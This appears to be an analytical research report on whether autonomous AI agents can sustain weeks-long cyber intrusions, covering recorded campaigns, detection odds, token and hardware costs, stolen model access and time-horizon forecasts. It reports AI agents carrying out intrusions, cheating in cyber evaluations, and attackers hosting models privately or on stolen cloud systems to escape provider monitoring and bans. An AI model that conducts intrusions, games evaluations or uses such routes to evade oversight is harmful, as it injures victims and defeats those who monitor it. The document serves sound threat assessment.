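|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 | At least several days | Several Claude instances, thousands of requests at peak | Chose targets, approved key steps | Control software and running files | Anthropic detected it and banned accounts |
| DeepSeek agent | One recovered session | One main agent, about 40 systems probed in its main search | One instruction | Session logs | No target gave way, and the agent exposed its files |
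| Taiwan | Four days | Up to eight sub-agents at once, 12 waves | Reportedly minimal | About 1,400 files | Unclear |
| Hugging Face | About four and a half days | About 700 agents, 17,600 actions | None | Shared message board | Most agents stopped at once, cause unknown, and Hugging Face locked out the rest |

None of these campaigns is known to have ended because the agents ran out of context or tokens. By comparison, intruders in Mandiant's figures stayed for a median of 14 days, and a median of 122 days in espionage cases. The table could therefore mean that agents cannot keep going for weeks, but there are at least three other explanations.

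Some intrusions by agents may end early because the attackers already have what they want. The operators in Taiwan had personnel records and access to connected organisations after four days, and perhaps wanted nothing more. CrowdStrike counted 26 full intrusions in 30 days, each lasting minutes, which also suggests that many attackers don't need a long campaign.

Defenders may also stop noisy campaigns early. If a campaign had a hypothetical 20% chance of being caught each day, about half of such campaigns would be over within three days and only 4% would last for 14, even if the agents could have worked for a year. Any noisy attacker would leave a record of short campaigns, whatever the exact chance of being caught.

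The third explanation is that long campaigns are missing from the record. We know about an AI intrusion only if somebody detected it and recognised AI's role. A quiet campaign with a 1% daily chance of detection would still be hidden after 14 days in 87% of cases, and after 122 days in 29%. Intrusions that used BRICKSTORM lasted an average of 393 days. A similar intrusion begun by an agent in early 2026, soon after models began to make good use of large token budgets, would probably come to light in 2027. The absence of a months-long autonomous case by November 2026 is therefore weak evidence that none exists.

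Investigators also learned of several of the known cases through luck or special access. Anthropic could see GTG-1002 because the group used Anthropic's model. Dream recovered the attackers' files, Unit 42 and Google found material that the attackers had left exposed, and Trend Micro had leaked conversations. An attacker who ran an open-weight model on private machines and made no such mistake would be much harder to study. Companies can be slow to recognize an intrusion even when they hold part of the evidence. OpenAI did not connect its own agents to the Hugging Face intrusion until 20 July, a week after Hugging Face had shut them out.

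Missing cases also limit what the records can show about memory and tokens. An agent that forgets its task on the second day, or whose operator runs out of money, probably does little damage and attracts no investigation. The records would then contain few such failures even if they were common. The recorded cases can therefore show that agents don't always run out of context or tokens over four or nine days, but they give little evidence of how often it happens.

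The records establish that the GTG-1002 and Taiwan operations and the Hugging Face agents got past the context window by keeping their progress outside the model. All three continued for longer than any one agent had to remember. The failures that investigators could identify were false findings, an untested assumption, unsuitable targets and too much noise. Token counts would allow a much better test of the budget explanation. Anthropic and OpenAI have the logs for two of the cases, but neither has published how many tokens its agents used.

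## What computing costs an attacker, and how scarce it is

Even without the agents' token counts, published prices and AISI's tests allow a rough estimate of what a long operation costs.

### The price of 100 million tokens

Providers charge different rates for new input, cached input and output, so the bill depends on the mix. With the step and summary sizes assumed earlier for AISI's tests, 100 million tokens cover about 1,400 steps. If the model writes a quarter of the 2,000 tokens that each step adds, about 96 million tokens are history that it re-reads, 3 million are new input and 1 million are output.

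In November 2026, Anthropic's *Pricing* lists Claude Opus 5.5 at $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens. Reading cached text costs $0.20 per million, and new text costs $5 if the provider also stores it for re-reading. With caching, the run costs

96 × $0.20 + 3 × $5 + 1 × $20 = $54.20

Without caching, the model reads 99 million tokens at the normal input price:

99 × $4 + 1 × $20 = $416

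The assumed mix seems about right. At Anthropic's prices for Opus 4.8, the cached run would cost $92, and AISI reported about $85 for a run of this size with the slightly older Opus 4.6.

DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, an open-weight model, is far cheaper. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate* (Franzen, 2026) lists off-peak prices of $0.15 for new input, $0.003 for cached input and $0.60 for output. At those prices, the same run costs $1.34. The table also includes Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic recommends for demanding long tasks.

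| Model | 100 million tokens, cached | 100 million, not cached | 1 billion, cached | 1 billion, not cached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $89 | $832 | $892 | $8,320 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $54 | $416 | $542 | $4,160 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, off-peak | $1.34 | $15.45 | $13.38 | $154.50 |

DeepSeek doubles its prices at peak hours. Other companies can host the model, and *Deepseek's latest AI model is smarter than ever* (Tom's Hardware) reports that some have charged less than DeepSeek in the past.

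Reading cached tokens used to cost about a tenth of the normal input price. It now costs a twentieth with Opus 5.5, a fortieth with Fable 5.2 and a fiftieth with V4.1-Flash, so keeping a long history instead of summarising it is much cheaper. In the earlier example, an agent filled a million-token window over 500 steps and read about 250 million tokens. With Opus 5.5 that run would cost about $60, or 12 cents per step, compared with 4 cents per step for the agent that compacts its history. An attacker who distrusts summaries can avoid them for a while by paying about three times as much per step.

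Long pauses add little to an attacker's computing costs, even though Anthropic's standard cache lasts only five minutes. Over the 122 days of a median espionage case, reloading a full million-token window once a day would cost $610. Reloading a 10,000-token summary instead would cost about $6.

### Comparison with human labour

The newer version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones, which would take an expert about 20 hours, in 6 of 10 runs. If such a model cost as much as Fable 5.2, a run of 100 million tokens would cost $89, or $149 per success. A human expert would be cheaper only if paid less than $7.50 an hour.

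The figures for longer tasks are much rougher. Based on the horizon data, an agent might need 250 million tokens for an 80% chance of completing a 40-hour task. Extending the same trend to 160 hours, or four working weeks, gives two billion tokens, which cost about $1,100 with Opus 5.5. A specialist paid a hypothetical $100 an hour would cost $16,000 for those four weeks. Even if the agent needed ten times as many tokens as estimated, it would still cost less than the specialist.

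At these prices, supervision can cost more than computing. Two hours of an operator's time at $100 an hour would pay for more than 350 million tokens with Opus 5.5. To save money, an attacker therefore has more reason to cut human review than tokens. But the operators of GTG-1002 had to check every claim because Claude's reports were unreliable.

A cheaper model isn't always the better choice for an attacker. V4.1-Flash costs about a fortieth as much per run as Opus 5.5, so it would be cheaper per success unless it succeeded less than a fortieth as often. But Tom's Hardware reports that an October revision of the model scored 45 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, compared with 58 for Opus 5.5, and ranked near the bottom of a test of whether models invent answers. On a monitored network, every failed attempt also risks discovery, and token prices don't reflect that risk.

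### Speed, rate limits and bans

A model's output speed limits how quickly one agent can work. At an assumed 50 tokens per second, an agent needs about five and a half hours to write the one million output tokens in a 100-million-token run. For a billion-token run, it needs a little over two days, plus the time its tools take. Anthropic sells a fast mode that produces output up to 2.5 times faster at double the price. Speed therefore matters to an attacker trying to finish before defenders react, but hardly matters in a campaign that lasts weeks.

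Providers also limit how much each customer can use at once. Anthropic has three standard tiers of limits and negotiates larger ones. In September 2026, DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing* listed limits of 500 simultaneous requests for its larger model, V4-Pro, and 2,500 for the smaller ones. The Taiwan operation ran at most eight sub-agents at a time, so limits like these would not have affected it. A swarm of 700 agents could exceed the lower limit if they all sent requests at once.

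Account bans are a more serious obstacle because an attacker cannot simply pay to remove them. An agent's files survive a ban, but its operator needs new access and perhaps a different model, which may not work as well with the old notes. The longer a campaign runs on one provider's service, the more chances the provider has to notice it.

### Hosting a model privately

An attacker can escape bans by running an open-weight model on their own machines, but the model has to fit in memory. According to DeepSeek (2026), V4.1-Flash uses only 8 billion of its 552 billion parameters to read a token and 16 billion to write one, but the machines running it have to keep all 552 billion available.

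The model's weights take up 552 GB at one byte per parameter. Eight Nvidia H100 chips have 640 GB of fast memory in total, which leaves 88 GB. That is enough for almost a hundred full context windows at 0.9 GB per million tokens of history. The real number would be lower, because the chips also need working memory and each history also takes a fixed amount. Even so, the long context adds very little to the hardware cost.

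The cost of that hardware depends on whether the attacker buys, rents or steals it. At a hypothetical rent of $3 per chip per hour, eight chips cost about $4,000 a week. The same money would buy at least 150 billion tokens from DeepSeek, even at peak prices. Private hosting is therefore very expensive for a single agent, but it makes sense for an attacker who has many agents to run or who values secrecy enough to pay for it.

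### Stolen access to models

Some attackers make other people pay for their computing by stealing access to language models, usually through a company's cloud account. Security companies call this LLMjacking. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) describes cases that Mandiant investigated during the year. Muncaster (2026), in *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m*, reports that fraudulent charges exceeded $100,000 in a single day in some incidents and totalled $1 million at some organisations before anyone cut off the access.

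Thieves made more than 500,000 calls to models in under eight hours and left the victim with a bill of almost $1 million, according to Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026). That is nearly $2 per call, about fifty times the cost of a step in the compacted Opus 5.5 run. The calls probably had very long prompts, made little use of caching, or went to more expensive models.

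A million dollars would pay for about 18,000 runs of 100 million tokens with Opus 5.5, far more than any known intrusion seems likely to have needed. Thefts on this scale are more plausibly meant for resale. The thieves in that case were supplying a service that sold unlimited use for about $60 a month, compared with $100 to $250 for a similar legitimate subscription. Techzine reports that sellers in an earlier campaign charged 40 to 60 percent less than retail.

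These discounts don't suggest that computing is scarce in general, because a scarce good would be unlikely to sell below its list price. Demand for certain kinds of access does seem to be growing, however. Infor.pl's *Ktoś używa AI na koszt twojej firmy. Ekspert Google ostrzega przed LLMjackingiem* reports that the average price of AI accounts on criminal forums more than doubled in 2026. Jamie Collier, a Google adviser quoted in the article, said that criminals pay for corporate accounts but offer little for private ones, so some of the rise may reflect more valuable accounts being sold rather than a shortage.

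Buyers may also want access that legitimate providers won't sell them. Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* (2024) found that some sellers served people whom providers had banned and customers in countries under sanctions. Sysdig sells cloud security and so may have an interest in high estimates, but its figure of over $100,000 a day in costs to a victim agrees with the bills that Mandiant later saw.

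In October 2026, Symantec described an agent that searches for AI models left exposed to the internet and uses them to run its attacks. According to Infosecurity Magazine, its instructions allowed up to 100,000 actions without human approval. At the per-step costs above, these would cost about $3,900 with Opus 5.5 and $96 with V4.1-Flash at off-peak prices. Such sums matter to a criminal who expects to earn little from each victim, and this agent was partly meant to mine cryptocurrency. Symantec also notes that using someone else's model hides the attacker's identity and avoids account bans.

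Symantec captured the instructions with a decoy that posed as an unprotected AI service and never carried out the agent's actions. The finding therefore shows what the agent was designed to do, not that it succeeded. The decoy received more than 127,000 requests from tens of thousands of addresses, though many may have been unrelated to this agent.

Stolen access is poorly suited to a long campaign. Help Net Security reports that the $60 service announced several outages, probably because victims had discovered the thefts and revoked the keys. Short jobs can finish before that happens, but an agent that works for weeks would have to keep changing its source of computing.

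### Are prices still falling?

Applying the same mix of tokens to older price lists shows how the cost of a cached 100-million-token run has changed.

| Model and date of price | Cost of the run |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | $275 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $92 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, November 2026 | $54 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro, May 2026 | $2.52 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro, early September 2026, off-peak | $6.07 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, September 2026, off-peak | $1.34 |

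The price of Anthropic's Opus line has fallen to about a fifth of what it was, and the models have improved. DeepSeek's prices both rose and fell within four months. In May, it charged $0.87 per million output tokens for V4-Pro. By 8 September, it charged $1.98 off-peak and $3.96 at peak hours for a newer version. Two days later it released the much cheaper V4.1-Flash, which it says outperforms V4-Pro. DeepSeek's cheapest model had also become more expensive since May, when the run would have cost $0.97 with V4-Flash.

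Runs can cost more even when token prices fall, because agents now use far more tokens. A test with a budget of 2.5 million tokens would have cost about $7 at Opus 4.1's prices, and a test with 100 million costs $54 at Opus 5.5's. The price per token fell by 80%, but the cost of the run rose almost eightfold. People who say AI is getting cheaper and people who say it is getting more expensive can both be right, because the first group usually means the price of a fixed level of performance and the second usually means the cost of getting the most out of the newest models.

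An attacker cares about the cost of each completed operation, which is harder to track. Opus 4.6 never finished the cyber range The Last Ones, so the cost of a success was unknown and possibly unlimited. A later model finished it in most of its runs, which made the cost of a success modest. Such a change matters more to an attacker than any discount on tokens. Once several models can complete an operation, the cost per success could rise or fall with prices and token use, and the cyber tests do not yet cover a long enough period to show which.

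### Who can run short of computing

The price of tokens is rarely a criminal group's main obstacle. Even if a shortage raised prices tenfold, 100 million Opus 5.5 tokens would cost $542, which is little compared with the likely return from a successful ransomware attack. Criminals who attack thousands of poorly chosen targets have more reason to economise, and so do those who need a strong model but cannot keep an account. Some buy from the resale services, which charge $0.10 to $25 per million tokens, according to Help Net Security.

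A state can pay for both tokens and hardware, but it has more to lose if a provider reads its prompts. SiliconANGLE reports that Google suspects UNC6508, an allegedly China-linked group, of running open-weight models inside cloud systems it had broken into. This keeps the group's prompts away from providers' monitoring, which is probably worth more to it than the money it saves. However, the group can lose this computing whenever the victim finds the intrusion.

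AI laboratories have the most computing and can use the most. If each of the 700 agents in the Hugging Face attack had used a billion tokens, the total would have cost about $380,000 at Opus 5.5's list prices. The billion is an illustration, and OpenAI's cost per token is presumably lower than what customers pay. A laboratory can run an operation of that size by accident, though a criminal group would find it expensive.

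High-bandwidth memory, the fast memory attached to AI chips, holds a model's weights and cache, so anyone who hosts a large model needs a lot of it. In a shortage, a state or laboratory that buys its own hardware would face higher hardware prices or late deliveries, while someone who buys tokens would notice only higher token prices or tighter rate limits.

DeepSeek's pricing is one sign that computing capacity is already tight at times. The company charges double for seven hours each weekday and says the two rates balance demand. An intruder in no hurry can wait for the cheaper hours, which make up almost four fifths of the week.

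## Trends and forecasts of how fast the limits are moving

Token prices have both risen and fallen within a year. The other limits change mostly when developers release new models. Context window size is the easiest of these to follow because developers advertise it.

| Date | Model | Advertised window, in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 8,000, or 32,000 in a larger version |
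| May 2023 | Claude (Anthropic) | 100,000 |
| November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo (OpenAI) | 128,000 |
| February 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Pro (Google) | 1 million |
| April 2025 | GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | 1 million |
| April 2025 | Llama 4 Scout (Meta) | 10 million |
| Late 2026 | Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 1 million |

The largest context window grew about 30-fold in the eleven months from GPT-4 to Gemini 1.5 Pro. A few developers have since gone well beyond a million tokens, but the main models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have mostly stayed near that figure.

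Agents made most of their progress after this growth had slowed. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists METR's estimates of the length of programming task that models could complete half the time. GPT-4 managed tasks that take a person 4 minutes, o1 (December 2024) 40 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) 12 hours. Task length therefore grew at least 18-fold after Google announced a million-token window, and a larger window can explain only a little of that increase.

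Window size is also a poor measure of how much text a model can use. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 both accept about a million tokens, but they scored 76% and 36.6%, respectively, on similar tests at that length. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* reports that Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games without instructions, when the test software deleted its reasoning after every move, and 99.9% when it could keep that reasoning. The model and its window were the same in both runs.

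### How researchers estimate a time horizon

A time horizon is a better measure of progress on long tasks, but it does not show which limit has moved. An agent's horizon can grow because the agent remembers more, makes fewer mistakes or recovers from more of them.

According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the organisation pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to do most of the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. For the remaining tasks it relies on experts' estimates or on times from quality checks. Each AI model then attempts every task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

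S(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a human needs for a task, h is the 50% horizon, and b sets how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is h × 4^(−1/b).

If the horizon rises from h₁ to h₂ between two models released m months apart, the doubling time is m / log₂(h₂/h₁). GPT-5 came out in August 2025 with a horizon of about 3 hours, and Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours six months later. That is two doublings, or one every three months. But Lee notes that METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. The doubling time is about eight months at the low end of that interval and about six weeks at the high end. Researchers reduce this noise by fitting a line through many models, but the newest models' horizons are the least certain.

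METR also restricts what counts as a long task. It wants tasks whose stages depend on earlier ones, such as repairing a complex system where every fix exposes another fault. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems do not make a 1,000-hour task, because a thousand people could do them at once.

### AISI's cyber series

AISI measures the same kind of time horizon on its narrow hacking tasks, but at an 80% success rate. By that measure, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, based on the trend since late 2024. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted, and in May AISI could not tell whether they were exceptions or the start of a faster trend.

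The series uses a fixed cap of 2.5 million tokens per task so that old and new models work under the same conditions. AISI acknowledges that the cap understates what the newest models can do, since they gain most from larger budgets. Without it, the newest models solve so many of the tasks that AISI cannot calculate a horizon.

Even with the cap, the top of the scale depends on the six tasks that take a person eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time. The results therefore give a rough lower bound on its time horizon but don't show how much longer a task would have to be before it started failing. Over a third of all the tasks have measured human times, and the rest have estimates.

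The 4.7-month doubling time does not depend on any single model, as it stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when AISI left models out one at a time. Other cyber estimates are similar. Peters (2025), in *Extending cyber task horizons*, reported a doubling time of about five months, based on five existing benchmarks. Lyptus Research, working with ten security professionals, found a doubling every 9.8 months since 2019 and every 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

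The agreement on growth rates is encouraging, but all three groups used METR's method, so they share its weaknesses. Their estimates of the horizon's length agree much less. Peters put the best models at 6 minutes in June 2025, and Lyptus put the best of early 2026 at about three hours. If the two figures were comparable, the horizon would have doubled about every seven weeks, far faster than either study found. Peters gave the models one attempt at each task, which probably explains some of the difference.

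As of 25 November 2026, AISI had not published a newer estimate in this series. In July it reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. If testers miss such cases, they give an agent credit for tasks it solved in ways the designers did not intend, and they overestimate its horizon.

### METR's series and its November update

METR originally estimated that the time horizon doubled every seven months. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calculates that after the January 2026 revision the horizon was growing about tenfold a year, or doubling every 3.6 months.

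METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes even the revised set of tasks as nearly saturated, meaning the best models solve almost all of them. When METR added an early version of Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with those tasks. Sixteen hours is therefore roughly the limit of the tasks and doesn't show the level that models had reached.

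On 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) presented METR's results on a new task set that includes much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks that models can finish still doubles about every 3.6 months. Most of the human completion times in the new set are estimates. METR's earlier estimates were often several times too high or too low, so "a week" could easily mean three days or two weeks.

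METR also added tasks whose results a program cannot check. In one, models designed tests of AI systems for METR's own use. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Faisal says the best model, Opus 5.5, was "borderline above the bar" on the design task, while every model a year earlier was clearly below it. There are only a few such tasks, so it is hard to say how fast models are improving on them.

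Some parts of an intrusion have results an agent can check, and others give no clear feedback. The time horizon for checkable tasks probably overstates how well an agent would do at the others.

### Tidy tasks and real work

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents complete tasks that the company's own researchers assign. Between March and October, the estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Success also varied with the type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

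These figures allow a crude estimate of a real-world horizon. Fitting METR's curve through the two points for each month, with the middle of each range as the task length, gives this:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | about 50 minutes | about 2 hours 15 minutes |
| 80% horizon | about 13 minutes | about 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon doubled in about five months, close to the published trends, while the 80% horizon barely moved. Two points are very few for fitting a curve, and the 80% figures lie far outside the range of the data. But Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used the companies' more detailed data and also put the 80% horizon at about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after allowing for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools, and at about 9 minutes at Google. Extrapolations from METR's chart give values 33 and 41 times as high.

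Some of that gap comes from different ways of counting human time. METR measures how long a task takes a skilled person who is new to the project, while an employee who knows the code may be up to ten times faster, so the same task looks much shorter in OpenAI's data. METR's scale is arguably fairer for intrusions, since someone breaking into an unfamiliar network is also new to it. Even a tenfold difference would leave a three- to fourfold gap. The slow growth of the 80% horizon is a bigger concern for anyone who relies on METR's trend, because an agent that improves mainly on tasks it completes half the time would be of limited use in a campaign that one bad failure can end.

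### What made the longest legitimate projects possible

Some programming projects by agents have already lasted as long as the median intrusion. In Epoch AI's MirrorCode test, one agent worked for 19 days without human help. Porting Bun, a toolkit for running JavaScript programs, to the programming language Rust took 11 days, with about 50 workflows running in parallel. In February 2026, the Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini described an experiment in which 16 agents wrote a C compiler, which translates C programs into machine code. The work took two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, averaging roughly a million tokens each, and the computing cost about $20,000.

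In all these projects, automatic tests showed the agents whether the code worked, and files preserved the project's state between sessions. A person supervised the Bun port. Carlini designed the compiler project's tests and harness but left the agents to do most of the work alone. Agents in the two team projects could also divide the work. Carlini's agents all got stuck on the same fault when they tried to compile Linux as a whole, so he had an established compiler handle most of the files while each agent worked on the rest.

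Under METR's definition, work that splits this easily counts as many shorter tasks, so the 11-day Bun port is weaker evidence of a long time horizon than the 19-day run of a single MirrorCode agent.

An intruder can keep notes as easily as a programmer can. An attacker can also have a person supervise, as the operators of GTG-1002 did, but then the campaign is no longer autonomous. Automatic tests and the ability to return to an earlier version after a mistake are much harder to replace on a live network.

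### From 16 hours to 160

A 160-hour task is four working weeks for one person, a reasonable stand-in for the labour in a long intrusion. Going from 16 hours to 160 is a tenfold increase, or log₂(10) ≈ 3.3 doublings. That would take about 13 months at one doubling every four months, which is close to the recent trends, or about 27 months at AISI's November 2025 estimate of one every eight months.

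A forecast depends as much on its starting point as on its rate, so the table adds two alternative starting points, METR's newer figure of about a working week for Astra and the 80% horizon of about 4 hours that Naam gives for Mythos Preview.

| Starting horizon | Doublings to 160 hours | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 8 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 hours at 50% success, May 2026 | 3.3 | June 2027 | August 2028 |
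| 40 hours at 50% success, September 2026 | 2.0 | May 2027 | January 2028 |
| 4 hours at 80% success, May 2026 | 5.3 | February 2028 | Late 2029 |

The first two rows nearly agree at the faster rate because the horizon grew at about that rate between May and September. In the third row, which applies to attackers who need reliable success, the same ability is forecast up to two years later.

These dates may be too late, because 16 hours was a lower bound for Mythos Preview and progress may be speeding up. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), researchers spent 11 weeks at the company and estimated how fast its models were improving on well-defined tasks. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the estimate was about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times.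 METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in the research. It also concluded, with low confidence, that there was no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months. If the doubling time fell from four months to two, going from 16 hours to 160 would take less than seven months.

This assessment is hard to weigh because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR says it is sure that faster growth in computing did not cause the acceleration, but the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, whose analysis Naam cites, conclude that higher spending and other inputs appear to explain much of it. Outsiders cannot settle this disagreement without the redacted data. METR also concedes that the index it used covers easily checked tasks and may exaggerate the real improvement.

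The dates may also be too early. The LessWrong post argues that growth sped up because developers moved more computing into reinforcement learning, which at first used only a small share of the total. Once that share is sizeable, computing for reinforcement learning can grow only about as fast as the total, so the post expected progress to slow again in 2026 or 2027. At the old pace of one doubling every seven months, the horizon would take 23 months to grow from 16 hours to 160. METR's November update shows no slowdown yet, but the predicted one could still come next year.

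More basically, the extrapolation covers only tasks where nobody tries to stop the agent. If a noisy intruder has a constant chance of detection each day, a longer horizon does not help it survive unless it also becomes quieter or finishes sooner. Researchers have published no trend for how quietly agents work. Results for several models on AISI's planned ranges with active defences would be better evidence about long intrusions than any of the horizons above.

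Most attackers also can't use the best models. OpenAI restricts Astra's most dangerous cyber abilities to a small group of vetted users. AISI found that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by 4 to 7 months in cyber tasks, down from 6 to 10 months for earlier open models. With horizons doubling every four months, an attacker who privately hosts an open-weight model has roughly 30% to 50% of the best horizon, and each date in the table comes about half a year later for that attacker.

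### Published forecasts and assessments

Few published forecasts directly address autonomous intrusions lasting weeks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is the closest to an official assessment, but it describes the situation in February 2026 and does not predict a date for such intrusions. It found that nobody had seen an AI system carry out a whole attack outside the laboratory, and attributed this to faults that still appear in agents' logs, although the campaigns of July 2026 have made the finding itself out of date.

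AISI wrote in May that the evidence behind its trend does not show how the pace will change, when AI will reach any particular threshold, or how test results carry over to defended networks. Google's threat researchers forecast that attacking agents will become stealthier, but give no timescale.

The boldest recent predictions are about AI in general. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of the scenario *AI 2027*, as expecting an "intelligence explosion" in 2027, meaning a period when AI systems rapidly build better successors. Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, saw "a reasonable chance" of a disaster with very many deaths, or the overthrow of the government, within six months. Mother Jones reports that most people who worry about such risks still expect them to be a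 few years away. If Kokotajlo is right, AI agents would reach the 160-hour horizon well before the dates in the table. But his prediction depends on how fast AI can speed up AI research, and is not separate evidence about intrusions.

Recent forecasts have been wrong in both directions. On 14 January 2026, a METR researcher predicted how far AI would get in software engineering by the end of the year, and within weeks explained in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) that the predictions already looked much too conservative. The original *AI 2027* scenario overestimated progress, at least if Naam's comparison is fair. It predicted that agents would by now complete tasks that take months, over 100 times as long as the tasks they complete reliably inside AI companies. The first forecast was about benchmarks, while Naam compared the second with everyday work. Anyone forecasting long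 intrusions has to judge which of the two a defended network resembles more, and there is very little data on that.
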